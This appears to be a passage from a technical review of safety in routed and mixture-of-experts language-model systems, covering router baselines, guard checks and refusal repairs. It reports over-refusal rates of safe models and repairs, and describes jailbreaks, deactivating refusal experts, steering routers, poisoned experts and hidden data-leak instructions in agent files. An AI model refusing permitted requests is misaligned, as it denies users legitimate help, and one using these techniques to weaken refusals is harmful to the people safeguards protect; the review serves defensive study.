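An operator could instead train the router on records of which models gave harmful answers. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested how much this helps. They used results from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, for 44 models and 393 harmful behaviours, each a request that a model should decline. One of the seven categories of behaviour, with 100 requests, concerns copyright, so "harm" here includes reproducing protected text as well as giving more dangerous help.

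Two automated judges had graded the answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. For each model, they trained a small classifier that estimates the chance of a harmful answer from the words of the request. The router picks the model with the lowest estimate. They tested the router on 200 random pools each of two, three and five models, and on all 44 models together.

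An operator who only wants to avoid harm could always use the safest model instead of a router. That model is therefore the baseline a router has to beat, and the benchmark result depends heavily on how the tester chooses it.

### Choosing the baseline in hindsight

For example, model A gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests in past tests and model B to 25%, so an operator chooses A. On new requests, the rate of harmful answers is 30% for A, 18% for B and 24% for a router. The router's rate is six percentage points lower than that of A, the model the operator would have used, and six points higher than B's. But the operator could not have known to choose B without first grading the answers to the new requests.

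Bhatti and Vaddina call B's 18% a "false floor". A router is trained on one part of the data and tested on another, while a baseline chosen in hindsight is selected using the test answers. The error always favours the baseline, because the hindsight choice has the lowest harm rate of all the models on the test, and a model chosen on training data can at best equal it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* had already proved the direction of this bias for accuracy, and Bhatti and Vaddina measured its size for harm.

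*LLMRouterBench* chooses its best single model in hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina checked this baseline using the benchmark's released results and found that, with the full pool of 20 models, choosing from the training data gives the same model. This criticism therefore does not undermine the benchmark's comparisons between its routers and its best single model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm

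The size of the error depends on how the tester divides the data into training and test sets. A *random split* puts requests from every category in both sets. With *held-out categories*, the test set contains kinds of request that are absent from training. For instance, a router might be trained on requests about weapons and fraud, then be tested on requests about copyright. This form of distribution shift is a harder test, and a more relevant one for a safety system because people keep finding new kinds of misuse.

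With random splits, choosing the baseline in hindsight lowered its share of harmful answers by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the size of the pool. With held-out categories, the reduction was 4.5 to 11.3 points. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers with held-out categories from a separate run, in which the smallest difference was 4.3 points instead of 4.5.

| Models in the pool | 2 | 3 | 5 | 44 |
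|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest model, chosen in hindsight | 18.7 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Safest model, chosen on training data | 23.0 | 19.5 | 16.2 | 11.3 |
| Router | 22.3 | 18.1 | 13.9 | 8.2 |

The router looks 3.6 to 8.2 points worse than the hindsight choice, but it is on average 0.7 to 3.1 points better than the model an operator could really have chosen. With all 44 models, every part of the test data had at least one model that gave no harmful answers. The hindsight baseline used a different model for each part if necessary, so its score was zero and even a perfect router could not have beaten it.

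Bhatti and Vaddina also show mathematically that the difference can come from two sources, whose non-negative contributions add up to its expected size.

- *Optimism* comes from luck in the test requests, which makes the hindsight choice look safer than it is. It is at most √(ln k / 2n) for k models and n test requests.
- *Regret* comes from choosing the wrong model on the training data. It is at most √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ, where m is the number of training requests and Δ is the largest change in any model's true harm rate between training and test.

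Under a random split Δ is zero, so collecting more requests shrinks both limits. When new categories arrive, collecting more examples of the old ones does not reduce Δ. These are only upper limits and can be far above the real difference. For 44 models and about 79 requests in each test part, the limit on optimism alone is 0.155, larger than the whole measured difference of 0.113.

### Why the median gain was zero

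The router's average advantage over the fair baseline is misleading because its median advantage was zero at every pool size. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of pool and test data, the router sent every request to the baseline model.

This follows from how Bhatti and Vaddina tuned the router. Its score for each model is

s = λp + (1 − λ)p̄,

where *p* is the model's predicted harm on the current request, p̄ is its average predicted harm over many requests, and λ determines how much the individual request counts. If the router predicts 10% for model A and 6% for model B on one request, but their averages are 8% and 20%, λ = 1 selects B. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 9% and 13%, so the router selects A. With λ = 0 it selects A for every request and has stopped routing.

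When the researchers tuned λ on training data, again holding out whole categories, the best value was almost always zero, because the router's predictions about individual requests were too unreliable on new categories to be useful. Almost all of the apparent benefit of routing came from a slightly better way of choosing a single model. Choosing one fixed model by its average predicted harm accounted for 98.2% of the router's average gain in pools of two and all of it in larger pools.

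An identity helps in reading such results:

change in harm = share of requests rerouted × difference in harm on those requests.

"Rerouted" means sent to any model other than the baseline. All other requests get the same answer with or without the router, so they don't change the system's safety score. If a router reroutes 10% of requests and the new models score 7 points higher or lower on them, the system's score rises or falls by 0.7 points. A 2-point gain would require models that are 20 points safer on those requests.

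With all 44 models, the router used the baseline's model for every request in three of the five test parts. In the other two, it replaced that model on every request, and the answers were 7.7 points safer on average. The overall gain in the table is therefore two fifths of 7.7, or 3.1 points.

Routing worked when the test requests resembled the training requests. Under random splits, the router was 1.5 to 3.6 points safer than the hindsight baseline, and it used more than one model in at least 59% of pools. Given one request that a model answered harmfully and one that it did not, the router ranked the first as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 65% for categories held out of training. A safety router may therefore help an operator who receives similar harmful requests from month to month.

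### How far the result extends

The 11-point figure should not be applied to other systems. When Bhatti and Vaddina used only one of the two judges, the difference for all 44 models fell from 11.3 points to 1.2. For pools of two, the difference was still larger with held-out categories (2.9 points) than with random splits (0.2). Removing the copyright requests also reduced the extra loss from held-out categories in pools of two, from 4.1 points to 1.1.

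The researchers repeated the comparison on six other sets of safety results. Counting HELM, the extra loss was clearly above zero on three of the seven sets. On SORRY-Bench, which had the second-largest effect of those three, the hindsight advantage with held-out groups was 0.8 points, compared with 4.5 on HELM. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, the advantage was 0.3 to 0.4 points under random splits and 2.7 to 2.8 points when whole groups of tasks were held out.

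They recommend that testers name the held-out groups, choose the baseline using training data alone, report any hindsight figure separately and publish every model's result on every request. None of the published router safety evaluations they found had released these per-request results, so nobody can recalculate those evaluations with a fair baseline.

### The safest model also refuses harmless requests

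Routing gains little on new kinds of harm, but always using the safest model instead would mean refusing more harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate and ranked 37th from least to most over-refusal.

A comparison based on harm alone would hide over-refusal, and a model that refused every request would win it. An operator should set limits for both harm and over-refusal, and test on harmless requests similar to its own users'. For a hospital, these would include ordinary questions about overdoses and poisons. The best choice of model may also depend on the judge, since Bhatti and Vaddina found that switching between the two published judges changed which model was rated safest.

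### Checks before the router

A check can reject a harmful request before any member receives it, so the result doesn't depend on which member the router would choose. The check can be a separate guard model or a reject option in the router itself.

Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested how well 22 open models could label each query as law, finance or healthcare, or reject it. The queries to reject included abusive text and harmless questions on other subjects. The score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of a model's accuracy on queries it should label (a) and on queries it should reject (b), so it is low if either accuracy is low.

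| Model | Valid queries sent to the right place | Other queries rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.69 | 97.37 | 96.01 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.48 | 96.71 | 94.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.42 | 90.74 | 90.58 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 37.29 | 99.75 | 54.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.43 | 31.17 | 42.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.11 | 99.97 | 30.67 |

Some small models did nearly as well as much larger ones, but those below about 2 billion parameters mostly failed. Llama 3.2 3B would score almost perfectly on a test that contained only queries to reject, but in use it would route only one in five valid queries correctly.

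Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models and made others less safe. Granite's accuracy on valid queries rose from 37.29% to 94.88%, but its rejection of unsafe text fell from 99.96% to 71.38%. The loss varied by language. With the examples, Granite rejected 83.39% of the text in Jigsaw, an English set of abusive comments, but only 53.91% of the text in the Slovak set. Anyone who changes the prompt of such a check should therefore retest it in every language it serves.

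The unsafe examples are mostly insults and hate speech, which look quite different from questions about law or medicine. The test doesn't show whether a model would reject a dangerous request on a supported subject, such as how to poison someone without detection. A router with the labels above might correctly classify that request as healthcare and pass it on.

A separate guard model delays every request. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), SafeRoute reduces this delay by using a small guard for most inputs and a large one only for hard inputs. However, a dangerous request that looks easy then gets only the weaker check.

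Routers also need protection from attackers, who can craft input that steers a request to a chosen model, including one that refuses less often. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that examines queries before they reach the router. It compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation. In their main tests, the detector caught nearly all the manipulated queries, wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries on average, and took 0.009 seconds per query. It wrongly blocked about 4% of harder but legitimate questions.

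The detector was weaker against attackers who knew how it worked and designed their input to avoid it, and those with full access to it succeeded about 30% of the time. Other defences did worse in the main tests. One general-purpose guard model flagged nearly all ordinary queries, another did about as well as guessing, and a majority vote among four routers had almost no effect. The detector checks only for signs of manipulation, so a plainly worded harmful request could still pass.

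### A refusal standard for every member

An operator can also require every member to pass the same refusal test before it joins the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that the security of a system with several models depends on its weakest one. Such a rule would have excluded Mistral 7B from the pair in the DSC tests. The rule should also limit over-refusal, and it should apply to each language separately because an average can hide a language in which the model rarely refuses, as it does in Tiny Aya's safety scores.

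The rule reduces the savings from routing, much of which come from cheap members. The operator has to find cheap models that pass, or else improve the refusal training of those that fail or put a guard in front of them.

Limiting how often each member complies with harmful requests doesn't guarantee the same limit for the system. If three members each comply with 2% of harmful requests, the system will also comply with about 2%, provided the router's choices are unrelated to the members' weaknesses. But if the members fail on different requests and the router sends each of those requests to the member that fails on it, the rate rises to 6%. An operator can find the highest rate that any router could produce on a test by grading every member on the same requests and calculating the share that at least one member complies with.

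This worst case can only stay the same or get worse when the operator adds a model to the pool. On 94.5% of the requests in HELM Safety, some of the 44 models refused and others did not. A large pool gives a router more chances to pick either a model that refuses or one that doesn't.

### Limiting what any member can do

Refusal is harder to rely on when models act as agents. A router chooses a model when the user's request arrives, before the agent has opened any web page, email or file, so it cannot take account of instructions hidden in them. On the AgentDojo tasks, Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router of this kind would have reduced harm by at most two points. The limit is low partly because the safest model in the pool already had a harm rate of 0.2%, so routing could reduce harm more in pools without such a safe model.

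The operator can instead restrict actions in the software around the models. A hospital could let its assistant read appointment records but require a nurse to confirm any message it sends outside the building. The restriction applies whichever model answers, and a misled model cannot remove it. It doesn't prevent harmful text, so a chatbot still needs to refuse harmful requests.

Bhatti and Vaddina examined existing test runs with four policies of this type: asking the user to confirm, blocking network access, auditing code before running it, and reviewing the plan a second time. In these runs, agents loaded instruction files with hidden orders to leak data. The orders succeeded in 47.2% of roughly comparable runs without a policy, and in none of 130 runs with each policy.

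The results showing zero successes are weaker evidence than they appear. The runs with and without policies often used different settings. After the researchers matched the settings, only 10 runs per policy could show a reduction, and zero successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 30.8%. A single automated judge decided what counted as a success, and in 60 of the 130 runs it graded the behaviour of the same model it was built on.

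The released files also contain no software that enforces the policies, and none of the runs with a policy shows signs of a blocked action. The agents may have read the policy and declined to act. In that case, the protection again depended on which model was answering, which is what a restriction on actions is supposed to avoid. A better test would enforce the same limits in software for every member, including the least careful one, and count how many legitimate tasks those limits block.

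## Tests of whether refusals survive when experts are joined

In a routed system, one model writes the whole answer, so an operator can test each model's refusals separately. These tests are less informative once developers join the models as experts in one network. The experts then produce each answer together, so the network may comply with requests that the models refused on their own.

Refusals can weaken in any mixture of experts if safety training changes only a few of the experts, because requests sent to the others are then less protected. They can also weaken when experts from different owners have had very different safety training. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem in ordinary mixtures, which are trained as one network, and the second in models made by averaging weights. Few experiments have used mixtures built from separately trained experts.

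### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Safety training typically uses harmful requests paired with good responses, such as refusals. Each example changes only the experts that process its tokens and the parts of the model that all tokens share. If the gate sends most of these examples to the same experts, the others learn little about refusing.

*SAFEX* (2025) describes a way to find the experts tied to refusal. It uses plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are versions of those requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

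1. Draw several samples of requests from each set and count how often the gate picks each expert.
2. Keep the experts that are among the most used in every sample, which removes those that stand out by chance.
3. Compare the two sets. Experts used heavily for both plain and disguised requests probably help to recognise harmful content. Experts used heavily only for the plain ones, which the model usually refuses, probably help to produce refusals.

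For example, suppose the most-used experts are 3, 7 and 12 for plain requests and 3, 12 and 31 for disguised ones. Experts 3 and 12 are then candidates for recognition, and expert 7 is a candidate for refusal.

The researchers then switched off the experts tied to refusal. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off 12 of the 6,144 experts across its layers (0.2%) lowered the refusal rate by 22%.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, use a similar comparison to make models safer. Their method, SteerMoE, finds experts that the gate selects at different rates for safe and unsafe inputs, then favours or suppresses them while the model answers, without fine-tuning. Across six models and 11 benchmarks, it raised safety by up to 20%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered safety by 41%. Anyone who can change which experts the gate selects can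 therefore weaken a model's refusals.

The 20% gain is the best result, and the gain can be much smaller. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried SteerMoE on two models with three kinds of disguised request. It raised the share of harmless answers by only 2 to 4 percentage points in both models.

### Whether the gate or the experts produce a refusal

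SAFEX and SteerMoE both use the gate's choices to locate refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, argue that the gate mostly follows the topic of a request and that refusal forms inside whichever experts it picks. They compared the gate's choices in three situations:

- a harmful request followed by a refusal, and the same request followed by a compliant answer;
- a harmless request with and without an instruction to refuse it;
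- a harmful request and a harmless one with the same topic and similar wording.

In all three, the gate's choices changed much less than they did between topics. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) also found that the "safety experts" identified from routing statistics do not reliably indicate where the refusal signal is.

These results don't rule out that refusals are concentrated in a few experts. The same few experts could handle most harmful topics and contain most of the refusal training. Switching them off would then weaken refusals even if the gate chose experts only by topic. A disguise can also change what a request appears to be about, which would explain why SAFEX found that different experts were used for disguised requests.

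The disagreement matters for repairs because, if refusal forms inside the experts, changing only the gate leaves the weak experts as they were. Liang and colleagues tested this on OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model. They gave the whole model further safety training, then made it process disguised requests with the experts the original gate had picked. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers.

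| Kind of disguise | Original model | After safety training | After safety training, with the original gate's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 |

Between half and three quarters of the improvement disappeared when the gate's original choices of experts were used. Liang and colleagues call this an *alignment shortcut*, in which the gate learns to send disguised requests to experts that already refuse, and the experts that comply are never properly corrected. The rest of the improvement remained, so training had also changed the experts. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because the trained experts had adapted to a different gate.

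If a joined mixture's safety depends on this kind of shortcut, the mixture could lose much of that safety when the operator retrains the gate to add another owner's expert.

### Members with different safety training

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which this happened even when the fine-tuning was meant to improve safety. A hospital that trains an expert on medical text could therefore hand over one that refuses less reliably than the model it started from.

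Most of the evidence on combining such models comes from averaging their weights. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024). As the 2024 study's title suggests, the concern was that one badly aligned model could make the merged model unsafe.

The members' origins affect how much of the weight change from safety training survives averaging. Suppose safety training changes a model's weights from *w* to *w* + τ. Averaging that model with the original gives *w* + τ/2, so half of the change is lost. If only one of four averaged models is safety-trained, three quarters is lost. But if all the members start from the same safety-trained model and keep its refusals, the average retains all of τ. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so this arithmetic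 predicts only the direction of the effect.

Later results fit this pattern. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merged models, each made from two descendants of safety-trained models. The merged models complied with almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) instead merged instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share grew and levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merged models became less restrained but gained little hazardous knowledge.

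Developers can limit the loss by restricting the merge. *AlignMerge* (2025) keeps the merged model close to a safety-trained member. In the paper's examples, ordinary merging sometimes produced borderline answers. The restricted version avoided them without copying the safety-trained member's blanket refusals. SafeMERGE (2025) merges only selected layers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes adding clinical expertise to a model without weakening its safeguards as an open problem.

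Testing each model before combining them does not rule out deliberate tampering. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that a manipulated model can refuse harmful requests on its own yet make the merged model unsafe. *MoEvil* (2025) reported that a single poisoned expert can also compromise an assembled mixture of experts.

The merging results apply most directly to Branch-Train-MiX and BAR, which average the members' shared layers. FlexOlmo keeps those layers frozen, so an owner can weaken refusals only through its own expert and gate row. That may be enough to weaken them, because the gate tends to send medical questions to the medical expert, whose training then partly determines whether the model refuses.

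### What each repair changes

Researchers have tried to strengthen refusals in different parts of the network. The table also includes BAR because Morrison and colleagues gave it a safety expert.

| Repair | What developers train | Tested on separately trained experts? |
|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE | Nothing; software changes the gate's choices | No |
| RASA | The experts most involved in failures, then the gate | No |
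| SEAL | An expert that processes every token | No |
| SafeMoE | The gate | Yes, small adapters on one base model |
| BAR | A safety expert, then the gate | Yes |

### Retraining the experts that fail

RASA, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes the experts and the gate in turn so that the gate cannot take the shortcut.

1. Pair harmful requests that the model refuses with disguised versions that it answers.
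2. For each expert, subtract how often the gate picks it for the refused requests from how often it picks it for the disguised ones. Select the 10 to 15% of experts with the largest differences.
3. Freeze the gate and train only those experts to refuse the disguised requests.
4. Freeze the experts and train the gate to treat a disguised request like the plain one, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty.
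5. Repeat with newly checked pairs, for three rounds in all.

If the gate picks an expert for 30% of the disguised requests and 10% of the refused ones, the difference of 20 percentage points would make that expert a likely candidate for retraining.

The next table shows results averaged over the three kinds of disguise. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests in XSTest that the model refused.

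| Method | OLMoE, harmless answers | OLMoE, over-refusal | Qwen3, harmless answers | Qwen3, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| SteerMoE | 30 | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| Gate kept close to a safe reference | 34 | 22 | 11 | 23 |
| RASA | 99 | 24 | 100 | 24 |

Kim and colleagues (2026) designed the method in the third row to preserve refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, so disguised requests test it under harder conditions than it was designed for. Their method is called SafeMoE but is unrelated to the SafeMoE in the previous table.

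RASA lowered scores on general knowledge and mathematics by at most two points. Its main drawback was over-refusal, which rose from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. Safety training of the whole Qwen3 model led to over-refusal rates between 50% and 97%. With RASA, at least 97% of the much larger Mixtral's answers were harmless, and its over-refusal rate was about 19%.

The near-perfect scores were for requests disguised in ways that RASA had trained the models on. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on persuasive requests alone, it gave harmless answers to none of the requests disguised in a second way and 6% of those disguised in a third. OLMoE also did poorly against an automated attacker that adapted its approach over a conversation. Even with an extended version of RASA, it gave harmless answers in only 45 to 55% of those tests.

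Two checks on OLMoE support the choice of experts. When the researchers restored the selected experts to their original state, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%, whereas restoring the same number of random experts left it at 92%. When they moved only the retrained experts into the original model, the share rose from 10% to 74%.

The location of these experts is less certain. In individual training batches, 86 to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. When the researchers averaged the differences over all batches, the leading experts were spread almost evenly across the layers. An operator looking for "safety experts" could therefore get different lists from the same data, depending on the method used.

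### Strengthening an expert that is always active

Some recent mixtures, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek's models, contain a *shared expert* that processes every token whatever the gate chooses. The layer's output is then

y = S(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where S is the shared expert and the sum covers the experts that the gate picks. Meng and colleagues train S to be safer, so that part of the protection no longer depends on the gate.

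Their method, SEAL, adds small adapters to the shared experts in every layer and freezes everything else. The adapters contain at most 0.25% as many parameters as the model. They learn from 41,251 pairs of answers, one preferred as safer, by minimising

loss = −ln σ(β(a − b)).

Here *a* is the change in the logarithm of the safer answer's probability since training began, *b* is the same quantity for the other answer, β is 0.1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If *a* rises to 5 and *b* falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.31.

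Meng and colleagues tested SEAL on four mixtures with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, and its average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Plain requests, before → after | Disguised requests, before → after | General tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
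| DeepSeekMoE | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

With SEAL, the combined models complied with far fewer plain requests but still complied with many disguised ones. A variant, SEAL++, protects the parts of the shared expert already linked to safety and gave broadly similar results. It lowered general scores by up to 1.4 points. None of the five general tests measures over-refusal, so the full loss of usefulness could be greater.

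The protection also depends on the other experts. When the researchers disabled safety-linked parts of Qwen3.5's other experts, the model complied with 13.2% of plain harmful requests with SEAL and 5.9% without it. Qwen3.5 has a very small shared expert, and Meng and colleagues suggest that training it disturbed how the gate used the other experts.

Training both the gate's experts and the shared expert may work better than training either alone. In Qwen1.5-MoE, compliance with plain requests fell from 27.5% to 22.2% after training three of the gate's experts, to 13.1% after training the shared expert, and to 8.2% after training both. The paper's abstract reports 4.8% for SEAL combined with a defence of the gate, but that figure comes from this experiment, under a test that also disabled parts of the model, and the added training changed experts rather than the gate. The paper's limitations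 section leaves combinations with gate defences to future work.

SEAL cannot be used directly on mixtures that have no shared expert, such as Mixtral. The designers of a mixture like FlexOlmo could make the public expert always active and train it with SEAL. The public expert would then run alongside whichever owners' experts were chosen for each token, but an untrained or harmful expert could still outweigh it.

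### Training the gate over separately trained experts

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of different owners. Its method, SafeMoE, starts from Mistral-7B and trains a separate adapter for each category of harm, such as cybercrime or economic crime. Each adapter learns from harmful answers, which also contain useful knowledge of the subject. The researchers then freeze the adapters and train only a gate, using 800 answers that are both safe and informative. The gate picks two adapters per token in each layer.

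With four adapters, an average of 83.5% of answers were safe in the four categories used for training, compared with 16.1% for the original model. With 18 adapters, 90.8% of answers were safe across a wider range of categories. In a version based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of safe answers rose from 11.6% to 62.4%, so more than a third of answers were still unsafe.

The researchers also replaced the four adapters with others. The table averages their results over the four categories. GPT-4o judged the answers and rated the safe ones from 1 to 10 for informativeness.

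| System | Safe answers, % | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 16.1 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the 800 safe answers | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| Adapters trained on harmful answers | 83.5 | 7.5 |
| Adapters trained on ordinary specialist text | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| Adapters trained on refusals | 99.5 | 5.2 |
| Adapters trained on 8,000 safe answers | 88.2 | 8.2 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to data owners because its adapters covered medicine, cybersecurity, finance and mental health. The combination was no safer than the original model, so a hospital that contributes an ordinary medical expert can't assume that training the gate on a few hundred safe answers will make the mixture safe. The mixture might be safer if the starting model already refused harmful requests.

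The method in the last row produces safer and more informative answers than training on harmful text, but needs ten times as many safe examples. Adapters trained on harmful answers are themselves risky, because anyone who obtains one can use it without the gate.

The system gave safe answers 84% of the time when it chose an adapter for each token, but it went back to giving unsafe answers when it had to use one adapter for the whole answer, as a router between whole models would.

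SafeMoE improved truthfulness and responses to general instructions, but Hashemzadeh and colleagues report trade-offs on MMLU and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The experiment shows that a gate can safely combine separately trained parts, but these parts were much more alike than full experts from independent owners would be, because the researchers trained all the adapters themselves on top of the same frozen model.

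### Safety training after assembly

Developers can also add safety training when they join full-sized experts, as in BAR. BAR scored 94 on safety, matching Branch-Train-MiX, which trained the joined network more extensively. Training only the gate was therefore enough for safety in this case, but it led to a lower chat score.

BAR's result is the best evidence that a mixture of full-sized, separately trained experts can refuse reliably, but one team made all the experts and included one specifically for safety. It is also unclear whether BAR relies on the kind of shortcut that Liang and colleagues found. One way to check would be to force the gate to avoid the safety expert and count how many refusals remain.

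FlexOlmo lets an operator switch off any owner's expert for some users. A mixture with seven owners therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible versions, and a safety test of the full mixture covers only one of them. An operator should keep any safety expert in every version and test each version that users will receive.

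## Studies of working multi-model systems and their failures

Most tests of voting and discussion grade one answer to one question. But an agent, a model that uses tools and chooses its next action based on the results, may take dozens of steps before anyone sees an outcome. To book a hospital appointment, for example, a system might read a letter, find the right clinic, check a calendar and send a message, with a different member model handling each step.

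### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing checks them, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With twenty steps, the probability is 36%. To complete 95% of ten-step jobs, the system would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Independence matters here as it does in voting, except that shared errors raise the success rate. If the errors from all ten steps fall on the same difficult 5% of jobs, the other 95% still succeed. If no job has more than one error, 10 × 5% = 50% of jobs fail.

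A check that catches and repairs 80% of errors makes a large difference, raising the reliability of each step to 99% and of the whole job to 90%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead proposes redundancy and consensus. If three models attempt every step and the majority answer is used, each step would be 99.3% reliable and the job 93%, provided the models' errors are independent. If all three models share half of their errors, the job succeeds only 76% of the time.

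Small gains at each step also compound over a long job. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 97% raises that of a ten-step job from 60% to 74%. The two or three points that pairs of small models gained on exam questions could therefore be worth having in a long job, provided the gain applies at every step.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Real agents notice some of their own mistakes and can undo them, so the arithmetic is no substitute for an experiment. The largest controlled one is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers, from Google and MIT, set out to hold prompts, tools and compute constant and vary only the model and the way agents worked together. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most with three working agents:

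- **independent**: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote;
- **decentralised**: the agents debate over three rounds and seek a consensus;
- **centralised**: an extra agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and checks the results;
- **hybrid**: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports tests of nine commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was withdrawn before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The table gives average scores in per cent, based on the preprint's detailed results.

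| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 21 | 34.7 | 31.9 | – |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | – | 27.8 | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 | 34.6 |

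Only financial analysis gained much from using multiple agents. Its questions divide naturally, so one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to search one source after another and covered less.

Using several agents hurt performance most on the planning task because its steps depend on one another. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the item, in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Only the crafting job was necessary, since every agent could already see the inventory and looking up a recipe took no time.

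The relative change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and teams. The software and command-line results are the least certain because each combination attempted only 20 tasks, so its score could be off by about 20 points either way.

The preprint is also inconsistent about compute. It gives every system the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, but limits a single agent to 10 iterations while allowing a centralised team up to 45 by its working agents alone. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly equal success rates, yet the reported number of successes per thousand tokens is about three times higher for single agents. This could not happen if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams did use more compute, that strengthens the evidence against them where they did worse than single agents and weakens the evidence for them where they did better.

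### How errors spread in each kind of team

Kim and colleagues measured errors in several ways. The last three columns of the table give the rates, in per cent, of leaving out earlier information, arithmetic errors that build up, and misunderstandings between agents.

| System | Turns per task | Trace-level factor | Omissions | Arithmetic drift | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2 | 20.9–24.1 | – |
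| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 0 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 1.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | – | 26.4 | 12.4 |

The factor of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run's log, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that these teams failed 17 times as many tasks as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed about half of them. The estimate is hard to interpret for independent teams because their agents exchanged no messages and the researchers counted no coordination failures among them.

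A simpler measure is the ratio of the team's failure rate to the single agent's. In the preprint, this ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails on 50% of tasks, a ratio of 1.2 means the team fails on 60%.

Teams whose agents checked one another's work, or had an orchestrator to do it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The result for independent teams is weak evidence about voting, because those teams had no way to outvote a wrong answer. Hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents, exchanged so many messages that new misunderstandings offset part of the benefit of checking.

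### Where the benefit faded

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents were unlikely to help once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 combinations, in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236s.

Here *s* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The expression is positive for weak agents, negative for strong ones, and zero at *s* = 0.17, a score of about 45%.

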